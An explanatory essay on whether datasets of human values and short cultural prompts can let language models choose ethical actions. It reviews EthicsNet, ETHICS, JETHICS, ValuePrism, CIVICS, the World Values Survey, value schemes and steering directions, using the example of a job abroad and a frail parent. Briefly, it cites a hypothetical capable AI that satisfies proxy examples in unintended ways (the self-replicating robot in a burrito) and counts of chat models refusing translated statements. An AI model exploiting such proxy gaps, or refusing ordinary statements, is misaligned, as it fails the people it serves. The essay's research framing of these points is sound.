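# Can a dataset of human values let language models find ethical actions from a few cultural prompts?

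## The proposal and the terms needed to assess it

Machine ethics is a branch of AI research that tries to make the decisions of computers and robots fit the moral expectations of the people around them. Much early work relied on rules that programmers wrote by hand. Another approach is to collect a large record of what people value and how they judge particular acts, then train a language model on it to infer the general values behind those judgements. A user then gives the model a few cues about a culture, perhaps three or four examples of what people there approve of, and asks what someone should do in a situation that is not in the record.

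The proposal seems to have no founding paper. Pieces of it turn up in a non-profit project of 2018 and in forum discussions, and researchers have since tested the pieces separately. Put together, they make four steps:

1. **Record values.** Moral judgements, stated values or survey answers go into a value dataset, which developers use to train, prompt or test a model.
2. **Abstract them.** The model gets from many particular judgements to a smaller set of general values that it can apply to new cases.
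3. **Infer a culture.** A short prompt tells the model whose values to use.
4. **Choose an action.** The model applies those values to a new situation and recommends an action, or takes one.

A weak early step can undermine the later ones. If the dataset contains almost nothing from rural Ethiopia, the model has little from it to use when prompted about that region, though it may have learned something about the place from other text.

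### How a model learns from data and from a prompt

The model is a transformer, the neural network design behind today's large language models. It breaks text into short pieces called tokens and represents each one as a list of numbers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention updates each token's numbers using those of other tokens, giving some tokens more influence than others. The word "care" therefore ends up with different numbers in a sentence about an ageing father than in a warning about a busy road. The model then uses the last layer's output to compute a probability for every possible next token. Billions of numbers called weights determine these calculations, and training adjusts them.

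Developers can put human values into such a model by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on thousands of recorded judgements and adjusting its weights so that its outputs match those judgements better. In-context learning does not change the weights. The user puts examples in the prompt, and attention lets the model's answer depend on them. The effect lasts only while the examples are in the prompt. A few-shot prompt contains a handful of worked examples, and a zero-shot prompt gives the task without any examples.

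"Few-shot" also has a broader sense. Stanford HAI's *What is Few-Shot Learning?* defines it as learning a new task from a small number of training examples, rather than the thousands or millions that conventional deep learning needs. This kind of learning may well change the model's weights. With large language models, the examples are usually in the prompt. In the proposal, "few" applies only to the cues about culture. The first two steps need a great deal of data, and a current model's general training already includes a vast amount of moral discussion. When such a model answers well, the value dataset may have contributed little.

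The cues can take several forms. *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation* (2025) sets out four options for estimating how a particular rater will judge an item. The prompt can contain no information about the rater, demographic facts, a "value profile" (a plain-language account of the relevant values) or some of the rater's earlier ratings. The paper writes the last option as P(Y | X, Eₙ(r)), the probability of a rating Y for an item X, given n example ratings E from rater r.

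Much the same scheme describes a cultural prompt, with a culture in place of the rater. A cultural prompt is text that specifies which culture's values a model should use, whether by example, label, language or profile. Because members of a culture disagree with one another, the model often has to predict a spread of answers rather than one person's mostly consistent ratings.

Steerability is how far a prompt, or some other intervention, moves a model's answers towards a chosen group's values. To measure it, researchers need to know what the group thinks, so they often use the World Values Survey (WVS), a repeated international survey of beliefs and values. A model can do well on survey questions and then recommend actions that do not fit its answers. The value–action gap is the difference between the values a model states and the actions it recommends or takes.

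One more distinction matters for everything that follows. Descriptive claims say what people judge right. Normative claims say what is right.

### Where the idea came from

The general idea predates the transformer. By the mid-2000s, researchers had suggested that human judges could rate thousands of actions and a machine could then find the principles connecting the ratings. The *Intelligence Explosion FAQ* from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the risks of advanced AI, discusses whether machine learning could teach a superintelligence a moral code.

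EthicsNet (2018) added a plan to build the dataset. The non-profit, whose founding chair was the machine-intelligence engineer Nell Watson, announced a public competition in June of that year for ideas on how to collect examples of pro-social behaviour. Its model was ImageNet, a collection of images that had given machine-vision researchers both training data and a common benchmark. Watson said that machines could learn to be kind as well-raised children do, but that they needed a "storybook" to learn from. The published introduction to a talk Amanda Askell gave in London in 2018, at the effective altruism conference EA Global, also makes a comparison with images. It says that an AI that recognises cats has probably learned from thousands of cat photos, so teaching one about human preferences will probably take lots of data too.

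EthicsNet's competition page, *How would you teach AI to be kind?*, argues that datasets had done more than anything else to bring machine learning into use, and that machine ethics had none. EthicsNet wanted to gather "basic ethical intuitions" quickly and simply, so that more people could take part. Most examples would show good behaviour, with some bad behaviour for contrast, and the dataset would be used both to train algorithms and to compare them. The aim was for machines to behave about as well as "a well-raised young human child or friendly dog". That is a sensible target for a first dataset, but the full proposal requires much more, such as guidance on whether to emigrate.

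Culture was a small part of the design. Judges marked entries out of 100, with 30 points for viability and 10 for being "culturally appropriate and inclusive", which meant considering the needs of multiple cultures and stakeholders. The page gives no way for a machine to identify which culture it is dealing with. Watson came closer in an interview, GOTO's *Machine Ethics, Artificial Intelligence & Humanity with Nell Watson & Priyanka Vergadia* (2021), where she described a dataset of pro-social behaviour from different cultures that would show how to be a nice person in whichever one you are in. She also roughly described the second step, saying that people learn morality less from lessons than from things like Saturday morning cartoons, where a child infers virtue from what the goodies and the baddies do.

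Five winners shared a prize pot of $10,000 in September 2018. One entrant had objected that a fixed dataset cannot teach ethics, because people learn norms by taking part in situations. EthicsNet appears never to have released the dataset. In the later paper *Personalized Constitutionally-Aligned Agentic Superego* (Watson, Amer and colleagues, 2025), users choose from written sets of rules, some of which cover cultural norms or religious guidelines.

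The transformer entered the discussion in a forum comment on *Reading the ethicists*, a May 2022 review of journal articles on AI ethics. The reviewer rejected comparing ethical AI systems on a shared list of dilemmas, arguing that making present-day systems behave well takes "bespoke solutions" for each domain and that a test on medical ethics is irrelevant to a self-driving car. In response, a reader imagined a transformer-like model that could judge ethical quandaries zero-shot, across a wide range of settings, and return answers that "we humans" would consider ethical. The reader assumed that someone had already tried training a text classifier on human-labelled dilemmas, and asked why it hadn't worked.

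One reply pointed to Delphi, a model built to judge everyday acts. Another said that such a model would not connect to the systems that make decisions in cars and hospitals, because they have no English-language interface and face situations too specific for a generalist to parse. The objection about connecting to these systems is now much weaker, since language models operate other software and carry out long tasks by themselves. But the comment leaves out the third step entirely, because it refers to a single "we".

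Charlie Steiner's 2018 post *Can few-shot learning teach AI right from wrong?* described an earlier design that also relied on a few examples. Half a year later, he quoted its core and criticised it in *How to get value learning and reference wrong*. According to Steiner (2019), the design had three parts. One algorithm learns a model of the world from unlabelled data, along with rules for predicting what happens next. A second uses that model and some labelled examples of good behaviour to classify which sequences of events are good. The system then follows whatever strategies lead to states that the classifier rates as strongly good. Like the proposal, this design relies mostly on broad learning and uses a few examples to specify the target. However, Steiner's examples had to convey what is good, while a cultural prompt only has to convey what one community considers good.

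Steiner expected the design to fail because human values are "a very small target to hit" and many other hypotheses fit the same examples about as well. Better learning would not solve this, because the hypothesis that fits best is "the things the humans would give as examples". People make mistakes, so the examples they would give can differ from what they meant. Steiner thought this difference would appear only once the AI was very capable and working outside its training conditions.

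People who hope that much can be learned from little evidence usually point to children. Kleiman-Weiner (2017) models how a child could build a broad moral competence from sparse, noisy observations of how a few people make moral decisions, and then apply it to strangers and unfamiliar situations. Oliveira, Barragan and colleagues (2025) extend the comparison to AI, arguing that systems should adapt to a culture by observing it, as a child raised there does. The comparison is encouraging for the second step but weaker for the third, because a child has years to learn one culture and a cultural prompt may be only four lines long.

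### A job abroad and a parent who needs care

Someone gets a good job offer in another country, but their parent at home has become frail and needs care. Should they take the job?

*DailyDilemmas* (Chiu, Jiang and Choi, 2024) contains 1,360 everyday dilemmas, each with two possible actions, and lists the people each action affects and the values it involves. In this case, one action is to take the job, which involves ambition, independence and financial security, and the other is to stay, which involves loyalty and family duty. Both actions affect the parent and the child, and perhaps a sister who would have to take over the care. Real families also look for other options, such as a later starting date or a paid carer, which a two-action format leaves out.

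The dataset built in the first step might include a survey respondent's agreement that adult children owe their parents long-term care, a rating that it was wrong for a man to leave his sick father alone over a weekend, and a comment praising a young woman who emigrated and supported her whole family. It will probably not contain this exact case.

The model would have to use thousands of such entries to extract principles like "children owe care to parents who need it", "adults may choose their own work" and "sending money can be a way of caring". It would also need some idea of which value gives way when two conflict, which is the hard part. Many people in very different places would agree with all three statements, and their judgment of the case depends on how they rank them.

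Suppose the user supplies three judgements from one community as cues: neighbours admire a son who gave up his studies to nurse his mother, they blame a couple who moved a grandmother into a care home, and they find it odd that an unmarried woman rents a flat alone. The model should infer that family duty ranks high in this community. It might reach the same answer more simply by copying the verdict on the son, because his story looks most like the new one.

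Even a correct ranking of values doesn't settle what to do. Where family duty comes first, a dutiful child may stay with a parent, or may go away and pay for the parent's treatment. The choice depends on whether there are siblings nearby, what care costs and what the parent wants, so a sensible adviser would ask about these things.

### What each step has to achieve

The data must represent the people whose values the model is supposed to apply. Even a large dataset can fail to do this. A million judgements from students would include very few from people who have nursed a parent, and a national sample can still miss the villages that most emigrants come from.

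The abstractions must carry over to cases unlike the recorded ones. In the forum post *Communicating concepts in value learning*, the author hoped machines could learn values from a few labelled examples and plenty of unlabelled data. A reader responded with the case of a very capable machine that is shown millions of good and bad burritos and asked for something more like the good ones. A burrito with a tiny self-replicating robot inside might pass, because it matches the good examples in every other respect and none of the bad examples had a robot in it. The post's author replied that a machine would deserve more trust if it also observed people eating burritos and what happened to them afterwards. A model that has only verdicts about parents and children, with no information on what happens to the parents, is similar to the machine that has seen only labelled burritos.

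The prompt must identify the culture, but the three judgements above would fit communities on several continents, as well as the older generation in a country whose younger people disagree. In Steiner's example, some gestures and broken Latin could get an ancient Roman to sort horses from other things, because the Roman already has the concept and needs only the label. Teaching the Roman to identify potassium-40 would take a long course of instruction, although it is physically much simpler than a horse. By the same reasoning, a short prompt should work for a culture that the model already represents well. If the model barely represents the culture, it will probably answer for the nearest familiar one or for a generic "traditional society".

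The last condition is a defensible link from values to right action. Olson describes the search for moral standards that hold apart from convention as arguably the main task of moral philosophy, and the first three steps contribute nothing to that search. Suppose the model correctly predicts that the neighbours expect the child to stay. That prediction is descriptive, and concluding that the child should stay requires a further premise, such as that people ought to follow their own community's norms when deciding what they owe their parents. Somebody has to argue for that premise, because asking more neighbours will not settle it.

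## What datasets of human values record

Researchers have recorded human values in at least four forms: verdicts on short scenarios, lists of the values at stake in a situation, institutions' published statements, and answers to survey questions. Each form leaves out something a model would need to advise the person with the job offer and the frail parent.

### Verdicts on scenarios

*Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) describes ETHICS, a dataset of more than 130,000 examples in English. Its commonsense morality section contains first-person accounts of an act, each labeled by whether the narrator clearly did something wrong. The other sections draw on moral philosophy. For the justice section, workers wrote reasons for treating someone differently or claims that a person deserves something, each labeled reasonable or unreasonable. The section on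 deontology, the ethics of duties and rules, pairs a request with an excuse, or a role with a supposed responsibility. The virtue section pairs a scenario with a character trait that it may or may not show. Utilitarians judge acts by the well-being they produce, so the utilitarian section ranks scenarios by how pleasant they are for the person in them.

Paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, wrote most of the examples in ETHICS. They were English speakers from the United States, Canada and Great Britain, and had to pass a qualification test. Other workers then labelled every example again. For justice, deontology and commonsense morality, Hendrycks and colleagues kept an example only if at least four out of five of these workers agreed. The commonsense section also has about 11,000 longer stories from a Reddit forum where people describe something they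 did and other users vote on whether they were in the wrong. These stories come from posts with at least 100 votes and at least 95% agreement. A correct answer in ETHICS is therefore the answer chosen by most of a small group of raters, or by nearly all of the Reddit users who chose to vote.

In the commonsense format, the job abroad might become two records:

The scenario "I took a job overseas and left my sick father with nobody to look after him" is labeled "clearly wrong", while "I took a job overseas after my sister moved in to look after my sick father" is labeled "not clearly wrong".

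These scenarios are invented, but they follow the workers' instructions, which were to write one scenario in which the narrator does something clearly wrong and another in which the narrator doesn't. The two are worded similarly to make it harder for a model to get the answer from a giveaway word. However, the worker has to resolve the dilemma before writing it down. The label doesn't record why leaving was wrong or how wrong it was, and the father may have urged his child to go. The deontology format is slightly better. It could pair the father's request for help with the excuse that a new job starts on Monday, which includes both sides of the conflict, but its label only marks the excuse as reasonable or unreasonable.

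*JETHICS* (Takeshita and Rzepka, 2025) followed the same method in Japanese and produced 77,896 examples. Workers on a Japanese crowdwork site wrote them, and three or four others checked each label by majority vote. Much of the content is specific to Japan and could not have come from translating ETHICS. Actions labelled unacceptable include throwing a stone into an offering box, taking a child to the public bath to practise swimming kicks, and being the only person to sing a children's cartoon theme at the end of a tearful graduation ceremony, though the last is arguably bad manners rather than a moral wrong. But the categories still come from ETHICS and its mostly Western theories, so JETHICS records Japanese workers' answers to questions they might not have chosen themselves.

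Both datasets are mainly for testing models. Hendrycks and colleagues thought ETHICS was large enough for testing but too small to "soundly load ethical knowledge into a model", which the first step of the proposal requires.

### Values attached to a situation

*Value Kaleidoscope* (Sorensen, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) introduces ValuePrism, a dataset that records the considerations behind a verdict but not the verdict itself. It links 218,000 values, rights and duties to 31,000 situations, about seven for each. Each entry lists one consideration, whether it supports the act, opposes it or could do either, and an explanation of the connection. When someone lies to protect a friend's feelings, for example, honesty opposes the lie and the friend's well-being supports it.

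Here is how the job abroad might look in the same format, again with invented entries:

| Consideration | Direction | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Value: family loyalty | Opposes | Moving away may leave the parent without a child's support. |
| Value: ambition | Supports | The job may offer chances that do not exist at home. |
| Right: to choose one's own work | Supports | An adult may decide where to build a career. |
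| Duty: to care for one's parents | Either | The child could give care in person or pay for it from abroad. |

This is much closer to how people talk about such a decision. It records the reasons and the conflict between them, but not how much each reason matters. It also doesn't record who would give each reason, so a consideration that would settle the matter for a whole village looks the same as one that would occur only to a philosopher.

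The situations in ValuePrism came from queries that people had typed into the online demo of Delphi, the model for judging everyday acts. Sorensen and colleagues filtered 1.3 million of these queries down to 31,000. GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, wrote all the values, rights, duties and explanations, in English, so the answers the dataset treats as correct are GPT-4's. Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge that a model trained on ValuePrism to judge whether a value is relevant learns something closer to whether GPT-4 would have generated it. They asked 18 people about each of 700 considerations and compared the share who found it relevant with the scores from models trained on the dataset. The correlation was between 0.25 and 0.31, where 1 would be a perfect match, so GPT-4's choices were a rather poor guide to what people consider relevant.

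### Statements from institutions

*CIVICS* (Pistilli, Leidinger and colleagues, 2024) contains 699 statements from published documents in German, Italian, French, Turkish and English, covering nine national contexts. The topics are immigration, disability rights, LGBTQI rights, social welfare and surrogacy. Many of the sources are official, but others are news agencies, civil rights groups and political parties. For instance, some German statements on immigration come from the far-right party AfD, and some Italian statements on LGBTQI rights come from the campaign group Arcigay.

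Native or near-native speakers on the team chose the statements in each language. Five of the paper's authors then labelled the values expressed in the statements, such as "anti-discrimination" or "right to housing", with three people working on each one. After discussing their differences, all three chose exactly the same labels for 638 of the 699 statements. CIVICS does not set a correct answer for whether a model should agree with a statement, because its purpose is to show how responses vary between models, topics and languages.

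The closest CIVICS could come to the job abroad is something like this:

> *The state must support people who look after a parent at home.* Country: Germany. Topic: social welfare. Values: right to health, right to family life.

This leaves out the child's decision and gives only a position on what governments owe to carers. It is also unclear whose value this is. A ministry, an opposition party and a campaign group in one country may all disagree, and CIVICS does not record how many people support each of them. Coverage is also uneven. Germany contributes 183 statements and the United Kingdom 15. The British statements are all about immigration or surrogacy, so a model would find nothing there about British attitudes to care.

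### Survey answers

The World Values Survey records each person's answers to fixed questions. The Policy Institute at King's reports in *Understanding shifting values in the UK and the world* that the survey has gathered the views of more than 450,000 people in 120 countries since 1981. The seventh wave, which ran from 2017 to 2022, was designed to represent all adults living in private households, whatever their citizenship or language. National teams drew probability samples, inviting people chosen by chance rather than relying on volunteers. The target was 1,200 people for most countries, 1,000 for the smallest and at least 1,500 for large and diverse ones such as China. A scientific committee reviewed the sampling plans before fieldwork. An eighth wave began in January 2024, with fieldwork planned until 2026.

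One of its questions comes close to the case of the frail parent. As *Family policy from a global perspective* quotes it, people say how far they agree that "Adult children have the duty to provide long-term care for their parents". The answers for Germany appear in the World Values Survey's *It is children duty to take care of ill parent (Q38)* (2023), and there is a matching page for Egypt:

| Answer | Germany (1,528 people) | Egypt (1,200 people) |
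|---|---|---|
| Agree strongly | 10.5% | 81.5% |
| Agree | 37.2% | 16.3% |
| Neither | 15.1% | 1.7% |
| Disagree | 28.2% | 0.3% |
| Disagree strongly | 8.0% | 0.1% |
| Don't know or no answer | 1.0% | 0.1% |

These are unweighted shares of the people in each data file, but weighting them to match the population is very unlikely to close a gap this wide.

A single record in this survey would contain only "Germany, Q38, agree". The answer captures some of how strongly the person feels, and thousands of records together show how much people disagree. There is no correct answer for an individual, and researchers who test a model against the survey usually compare it with the spread of answers in a country. A model that made every simulated German agree would therefore do badly, even though agreement is the most common answer.

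The survey leaves out nearly everything about the situation. It doesn't mention the job offer, the sister or the cost of care, and it doesn't show whether paying for a nurse from abroad would count as care. The catalogue's short label for this question also mentions an "ill parent", though the question itself doesn't mention illness. A developer who built training records from the labels would therefore teach a model a slightly different claim from the one people responded to.

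### How collection shapes the content

Clausen, Kutuzov and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Moral Judgment by Large Language Models*, reviewed 45 datasets and found that 27 of them belong to a network of datasets that borrow items or examples from one another. Most of the 27 derive from ETHICS or from two other collections that also rely on Reddit and crowdworkers. A researcher who tests a model on five of these benchmarks may be using many of the same people's judgements each time.

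The Reddit users and crowdworkers whose judgments these datasets record are not representative of humanity. Clausen and colleagues describe Reddit's users as mainly young men in North America, and crowdworkers as often liberal, younger and North American. The ETHICS paper gives no demographic details about its annotators, so nobody can correct for the imbalance. Clausen and colleagues also object to asking crowdworkers to turn moral theories into examples, because many of the results look more like etiquette, personal preference or common sense. For example, one deontology item in ETHICS is about whether a dog needs a walk half an hour after its last one.

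Survey researchers choose their respondents far more carefully, but people tend to give an interviewer the respectable answer. For example, a man whose mother is in the next room may not want to say that he owes her nothing. People are probably more candid on an anonymous forum, but its users are a much narrower group.

#### Removing disagreement

The instructions for ETHICS told workers to avoid divisive subjects such as mercy killing, and the dataset leaves out scenarios on which raters disagreed. These exclusions are reasonable for a test, since a disputed answer can't fairly count against a model. They are a serious loss for the proposal, though, because cultural prompts are most useful where people disagree.

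The filter can also let through questions on which a population is divided. Suppose a population is split exactly in half over whether the child should stay. If five people are drawn from it at random, at least four will still give the same answer 37.5% of the time. A four-out-of-five rule would discard most such cases but label the rest as if there were a consensus. The German survey answers are nearly this divided, with 57% of those who took a side agreeing that children have the duty and 43% disagreeing.

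Raters of JETHICS agreed far more on some kinds of items than on others. Takeshita and Rzepka measured agreement with kappa, a statistic that is 0 when raters agree no more often than chance would predict and 1 when they always agree. Kappa was 0.78 for duties that come with a role, but only 0.18 for the utilitarian items, which make up a quarter of the dataset. Takeshita and Rzepka attribute the low agreement to people's different ideas of well-being, and argue that the dataset's quality didn't suffer because they excluded items with significant disagreement. It is hard to be as confident, because only three or four people checked each item and some of the majorities on the remaining items are probably due to chance. Elsewhere, they warn that the labels do not necessarily show which actions are morally right.

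Dataset builders can preserve disagreement. Hendrycks and colleagues set aside about 1,000 Reddit stories with nearly even votes to test whether models could recognise controversial cases, though these stories have no verdict attached. Some later datasets, including UniMoral and IndieValueCatalog, keep more information about the individuals who gave the answers.

#### Translation

Most of the datasets that Clausen and colleagues reviewed are in English. Translating them is the cheapest way to reach other languages, but the translations can all keep one country's moral standards. MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam for language models, includes questions about moral standards in the United States as of 2020. Human translators translated the exam for OpenAI, but these questions are still about American standards, so a model has to give the American answer in any language to score well.

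Translating a statement can change how a model responds, even when the meaning stays much the same. Pistilli and colleagues gave five chat models the CIVICS statements in the original languages and in English translation. They counted 351 refusals, of which 240 were to English translations of German, Turkish, Italian and French statements. A researcher who used only the English versions would have misjudged how the models handled the originals. The models date from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones may refuse different statements.

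To check ETHICS across cultures, Hendrycks and colleagues had ten English-speaking workers in India relabel each short commonsense item in the test set, in its original English. The workers' majority answer matched the existing label 93.9% of the time. Hendrycks and colleagues suspect that idioms and misunderstandings account for many of the mismatches. But the high agreement is weak evidence that the two countries share a morality, because they had already removed the items on which the original raters disagreed.

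The alternative is to write new material in each language, as Takeshita and Rzepka did. This raises the question of who defines the local morality. CMoralEval, a dataset written for China, draws on Confucianism and on the Communist Party's definition of civic morality. The World Values Survey has to translate because its questions must be comparable across countries, and a central team monitors the process. People may still understand a good translation differently. "Long-term care" may suggest a professional service to a German and ordinary family life to an Egyptian.

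#### Values that a model generated

Sorensen and colleagues had crowdworkers check a tenth of ValuePrism. All three annotators rated 91% of the values, rights and duties as good, which is the figure usually cited for the dataset's quality. All three also approved the direction of 87% of the entries (supports, opposes or either). Because these figures required all three annotators to agree, they are good evidence that GPT-4 seldom wrote nonsense.

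The annotators' approval is much weaker evidence that the lists are complete than that their entries are sensible. Annotators could also add missing considerations, and did so only 0.35% of the time, but approving a sensible list is easier than noticing a gap in it, especially for someone who shares the list's assumptions. Sorensen and colleagues looked for such gaps by having 613 people from varied social and demographic groups judge 683 entries across 100 situations, and found no statistically significant differences between the groups. However, all 613 lived in the United States, so the study could not have found a consideration that is obvious in another country but unfamiliar there. Some groups were also tiny, with only nine people describing their gender as non-binary or other.

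Sorensen and colleagues accept that GPT-4 may have reproduced the values of majority groups. Clausen and colleagues worry that using one model's output to judge another model's morals may be circular. A newer model would probably write longer and more varied lists, but someone would still have to check them with people outside the United States.

### Learning by acting

All these datasets assume that people learn ethics by studying solved cases. Gordon Worley rejected this assumption in *A developmentally-situated approach to AI ethics*, his 2018 entry to the EthicsNet competition. He argued that a child does things, sees how other people react, and gradually generalises from those episodes, often without realising that they have anything to do with ethics. What a child can learn also depends on how well it understands the world, so parents tell a small child never to hit anyone and explain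 self-defence later.

Worley saw no special reason why AI should be an exception, so he expected a conventional dataset to fall short. This step is the most open to doubt, because language models have learned to predict many moral judgements from text, without any childhood. That suggests they are an exception at least in prediction, but we don't yet know whether they can learn to behave well in the same way.

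Worley proposed a framework for generating situations in which an AI could learn, rather than a dataset. His example was a personal assistant like Siri. Users would ask it to do ordinary things and say when they liked what it did or would have preferred something else. The assistant would learn morals as a by-product of useful work, as children usually do. It would also indicate how sophisticated it was, so that users would know whether to correct it as they would a child or an adult. To learn the norms of several cultures, it would need users from all of them, and Worley admitted that their feedback would conflict and that nobody knew how to resolve the conflicts.

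The plan is slow because it runs at the speed of human conversation, and it depends on companies agreeing to build it into their products. It also assumes a machine that already has the goal of learning norms, and Worley treated giving it that goal as a separate problem. Part of the plan is now routine, though. Developers ask users to rate an assistant's replies and use the ratings in training, although a rating may reflect how pleasant a reply was more than whether it was right.

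Dataset builders can reasonably reply that people have already written down much of this feedback. In the Reddit stories in ETHICS, for example, someone describes what they did, and readers cast at least a hundred votes on whether they were in the wrong. Advice columns, memoirs and novels contain many more cases, often including the consequences. A model can learn from millions of mistakes that other people have described, without making them itself.

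The reply is more convincing about knowledge of norms than about the habit of following them. A Reddit post gives one side of the story, told by the person who gains most from a favorable account, and the voters are strangers rather than the people affected. The feedback also concerns what a human did, so it can't correct an assistant's own tendencies, such as giving advice before asking whether the parent has anyone else. Worley's assistant could learn from such a mistake if the user objected. But it would have trouble learning from its advice on whether to leave, because the child may not know for years whether leaving was a mistake, and by then is unlikely to go back and rate the advice.

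## Reducing many judgements to a few general values

The proposal's second step needs general values that a model can apply to cases outside the dataset. Researchers can choose these values in advance, usually from social science, or let a model form its own representation from the data.

### Schemes from social science

The psychologist Shalom Schwartz proposed one of the best-known schemes. *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* (2025) lists its ten basic values as achievement, benevolence, conformity, hedonism, power, security, self-direction, stimulation, tradition and universalism. Schwartz arranged them in a circle, with values that usually go together close to each other and values that tend to conflict on opposite sides. For example, benevolence is near universalism, while self-direction is across from conformity.

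The circle makes the theory easy to test. *Steering Geometry* (Abootorabi, Saghafian and colleagues, 2026) uses a version with 20 values, each 18 degrees from the next, and takes the cosine of the angle between two values as their expected similarity. This is 0.95 for neighbouring values, 0 for values a quarter of the circle apart, and −1 for opposites.

Somebody still has to connect the records in a dataset to the values. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) does this for the World Values Survey by marking each question as evidence for or against one or more of Schwartz's ten values, then adding up a model's answers, counting each as positive or negative for that value. The marking takes some judgement, because agreeing that adult children must provide long-term care for their parents could be evidence of benevolence, tradition or conformity. Nearly all the Egyptians surveyed agreed, so Egypt would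 look more benevolent or more conformist depending on how researchers marked questions like this one.

Moral foundations theory, another scheme from psychology, starts from the concerns behind moral judgements. Abootorabi and colleagues list six foundations in its revised version: care, equality, proportionality (people should get what they deserve), loyalty, authority and purity. The reasons to stay with a frail parent fit easily under care, loyalty and authority, but the reasons to take the job have no obvious place because none of the six is about running one's own life.

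The Inglehart–Welzel map, named after the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel, reduces a country's survey answers to two coordinates. One axis runs from traditional to secular-rational values and the other from survival to self-expression. *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models* (Dang, Kieu and Masud, 2026) lists the ten survey questions behind the axes. A country is more traditional if its people think God is very important, want children to learn obedience and faith rather than independence, reject abortion, take pride in their nation and favour respect for authority. It is closer to the survival end if its people put security before self-expression, are not very happy, reject homosexuality, would not sign a petition and are wary of others.

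None of these questions is about looking after parents, so a model given only a country's position on the map would have to predict its people's views on the frail parent from their views on God and abortion. The prediction might often be right, because such attitudes tend to go together.

*High-Dimension Human Value Representation in Large Language Models* (Cahyawijaya, Chen and colleagues, 2025) argues that six, ten or 19 dimensions are too few to fully describe a language model's values. This is probably true, but small schemes have practical advantages. A survey of 1,200 people is enough to estimate two coordinates, and a user can read "family duty ranks high here" and disagree.

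### A weighted sum of values

The simplest way to use such a scheme is to add up how well an action does on each value, counting some values more than others. For culture *c*, the score of action *a* in situation *s* is

score(c, s, a) = Σₖ w(c, k) × f(k, s, a)

Here w(c, k) is the weight (not a neural network weight) that culture c gives to value *k*, and f(k, s, a) is how well action a serves that value in situation s, from −1 for a serious violation to 1 for complete success. The sum runs over all the values in the scheme, and the model recommends the action with the highest score.

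The formula is attractive for the proposal because only w depends on the culture. The value dataset could supply f once for everybody, and a cultural prompt would only have to convey a few weights.

Take the job abroad, with two values and some invented scores:

| Action | Duty to parents | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Stay | 1 | −0.8 |
| Go | −0.7 | 1 |

Suppose one culture gives duty a weight of 0.7 and autonomy a weight of 0.3. Staying scores 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × (−0.8) = 0.46, and going scores 0.7 × (−0.7) + 0.3 × 1 = −0.19, so the model recommends staying. In a culture with the opposite weights, going scores 0.49 and staying scores −0.26, so the model recommends going. The two actions tie when duty has a weight of about 0.51, so with these scores the model nearly always recommends the action favoured by the value with the greater weight.

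Now suppose that people in the first culture think a child who sends money home is doing their duty, though not quite as well as a child who stays. Going then scores 0.6 on duty instead of −0.7. Its total rises to 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.72, above the 0.46 for staying, although the culture's weights have not changed. Staying would now score higher only if duty had a weight of more than about 0.82.

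Cultures can therefore differ over what a value requires as well as how much it matters, and a model that adjusts only the weight of each value will miss this. It would infer from the first culture's approval of emigrants that people there care little about duty to parents, which is nearly the opposite of the truth. If a user's new job paid too little to send anything home, the model would still recommend going, while the neighbours would expect the user to stay.

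The obvious fix is to let f depend on the culture too. That would be more accurate but would require much more data. Ten values and 100 cultures need only 1,000 weights, whereas a separate f for each culture needs a score for every combination of value, situation and action. Collecting those scores would be close to collecting all the original judgements again.

There is some evidence that a value's effect on a model's verdicts changes with the language. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) compared verdicts on moral dilemmas with the moral foundations that appeared in the wording, and found that the relationship between these foundations and the acts a model would permit differed across languages. This finding is about models rather than people, and it doesn't distinguish between giving a value a different weight and having a different idea of what it requires.

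Adding the scores also lets other values outweigh any one value if they score high enough. The formula therefore struggles to represent a community that forbids leaving a helpless parent, whatever the gain. A very large weight on duty would produce the ban, but it would also make missing a Sunday phone call worse than giving up a career.

### Representations that a model learns

Researchers can also train a network to turn text into numbers that track differences in values, without naming the values. Nobody then has to decide whether caring for a parent, for example, is benevolence or conformity.

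To build a system called UniVaR, Cahyawijaya and colleagues collected 87 values from earlier studies and had language models write questions to bring them out, such as whether someone would put their own needs before their community's. With paraphrases, this came to about 21,000 questions. The team translated the questions into 25 languages, asked chat models to answer them, and translated the answers back into English so that an answer's language would not reveal its source. They then trained a small network on answers from eight models to place answers from the same model and original language close together, and other answers further apart.

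The researchers tested whether UniVaR could be used to identify which of 127 combinations of model and language had produced an answer, where random guessing would succeed 0.8% of the time. When they classified each answer by its nearest neighbours, accuracy was 20.4% with UniVaR and 4.0% with the best ordinary text representation. A trained linear classifier narrowed the gap to 18.7% against 11.8%. UniVaR might have been capturing a model's writing style rather than its values, so the researchers also tested it on questions that have little to do with values, such as programming tasks. Accuracy fell to about 2.6%, which suggests that style does not explain most of UniVaR's accuracy on the original questions.

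On UniVaR's map, answers in the languages of related cultures tended to be near one another. Chinese was close to Japanese and Korean, and Indonesian was close to Malay and Arabic. This grouping resembles abstraction, though UniVaR learned from models' answers in each language rather than people's. Aya and Jais, two models trained on a lot of translated text, gave similar answers in every language, so the map partly reflects where the training text came from. The chat models, which include ChatGPT and Llama 2, are also from an older generation.

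UniVaR's numbers aren't labelled either, so they can show that French and German answers are close together, but not whether those answers agree about parents.

#### Values as directions inside a model

Other researchers look for values inside the language model. A token's hidden state is the list of numbers that represents it in a given layer, and a direction is a particular way of changing all those numbers at once. One way to find the direction for a value is to average the hidden states for text that expresses the value and subtract the average for text that doesn't. Researchers can then steer the model, which means adding the direction to the hidden state while the model is running to push its answers towards that value.

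Abootorabi and colleagues used a dataset of about 26,000 questions with contrasting answers to find directions for 20 values. The directions only partly formed Schwartz's circle. The best result came from the base version of Qwen3.5-9B, a nine-billion-parameter model that had not been trained to follow instructions. Its measured similarities had a rank correlation of 0.51 with the expected ones, where 1 would be a perfect match. The correlation was 0.33 for the version trained further to follow instructions. Larger models generally matched the circle better.

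Three other methods searched directly for any change to the hidden state that would produce the desired answers. They worked about as well on the value they targeted, but the directions they found had almost no relation to the circle. They also shifted neighbouring and opposing values less predictably. Getting a model to give the right answers about a value is therefore poor evidence that it has a general concept of that value.

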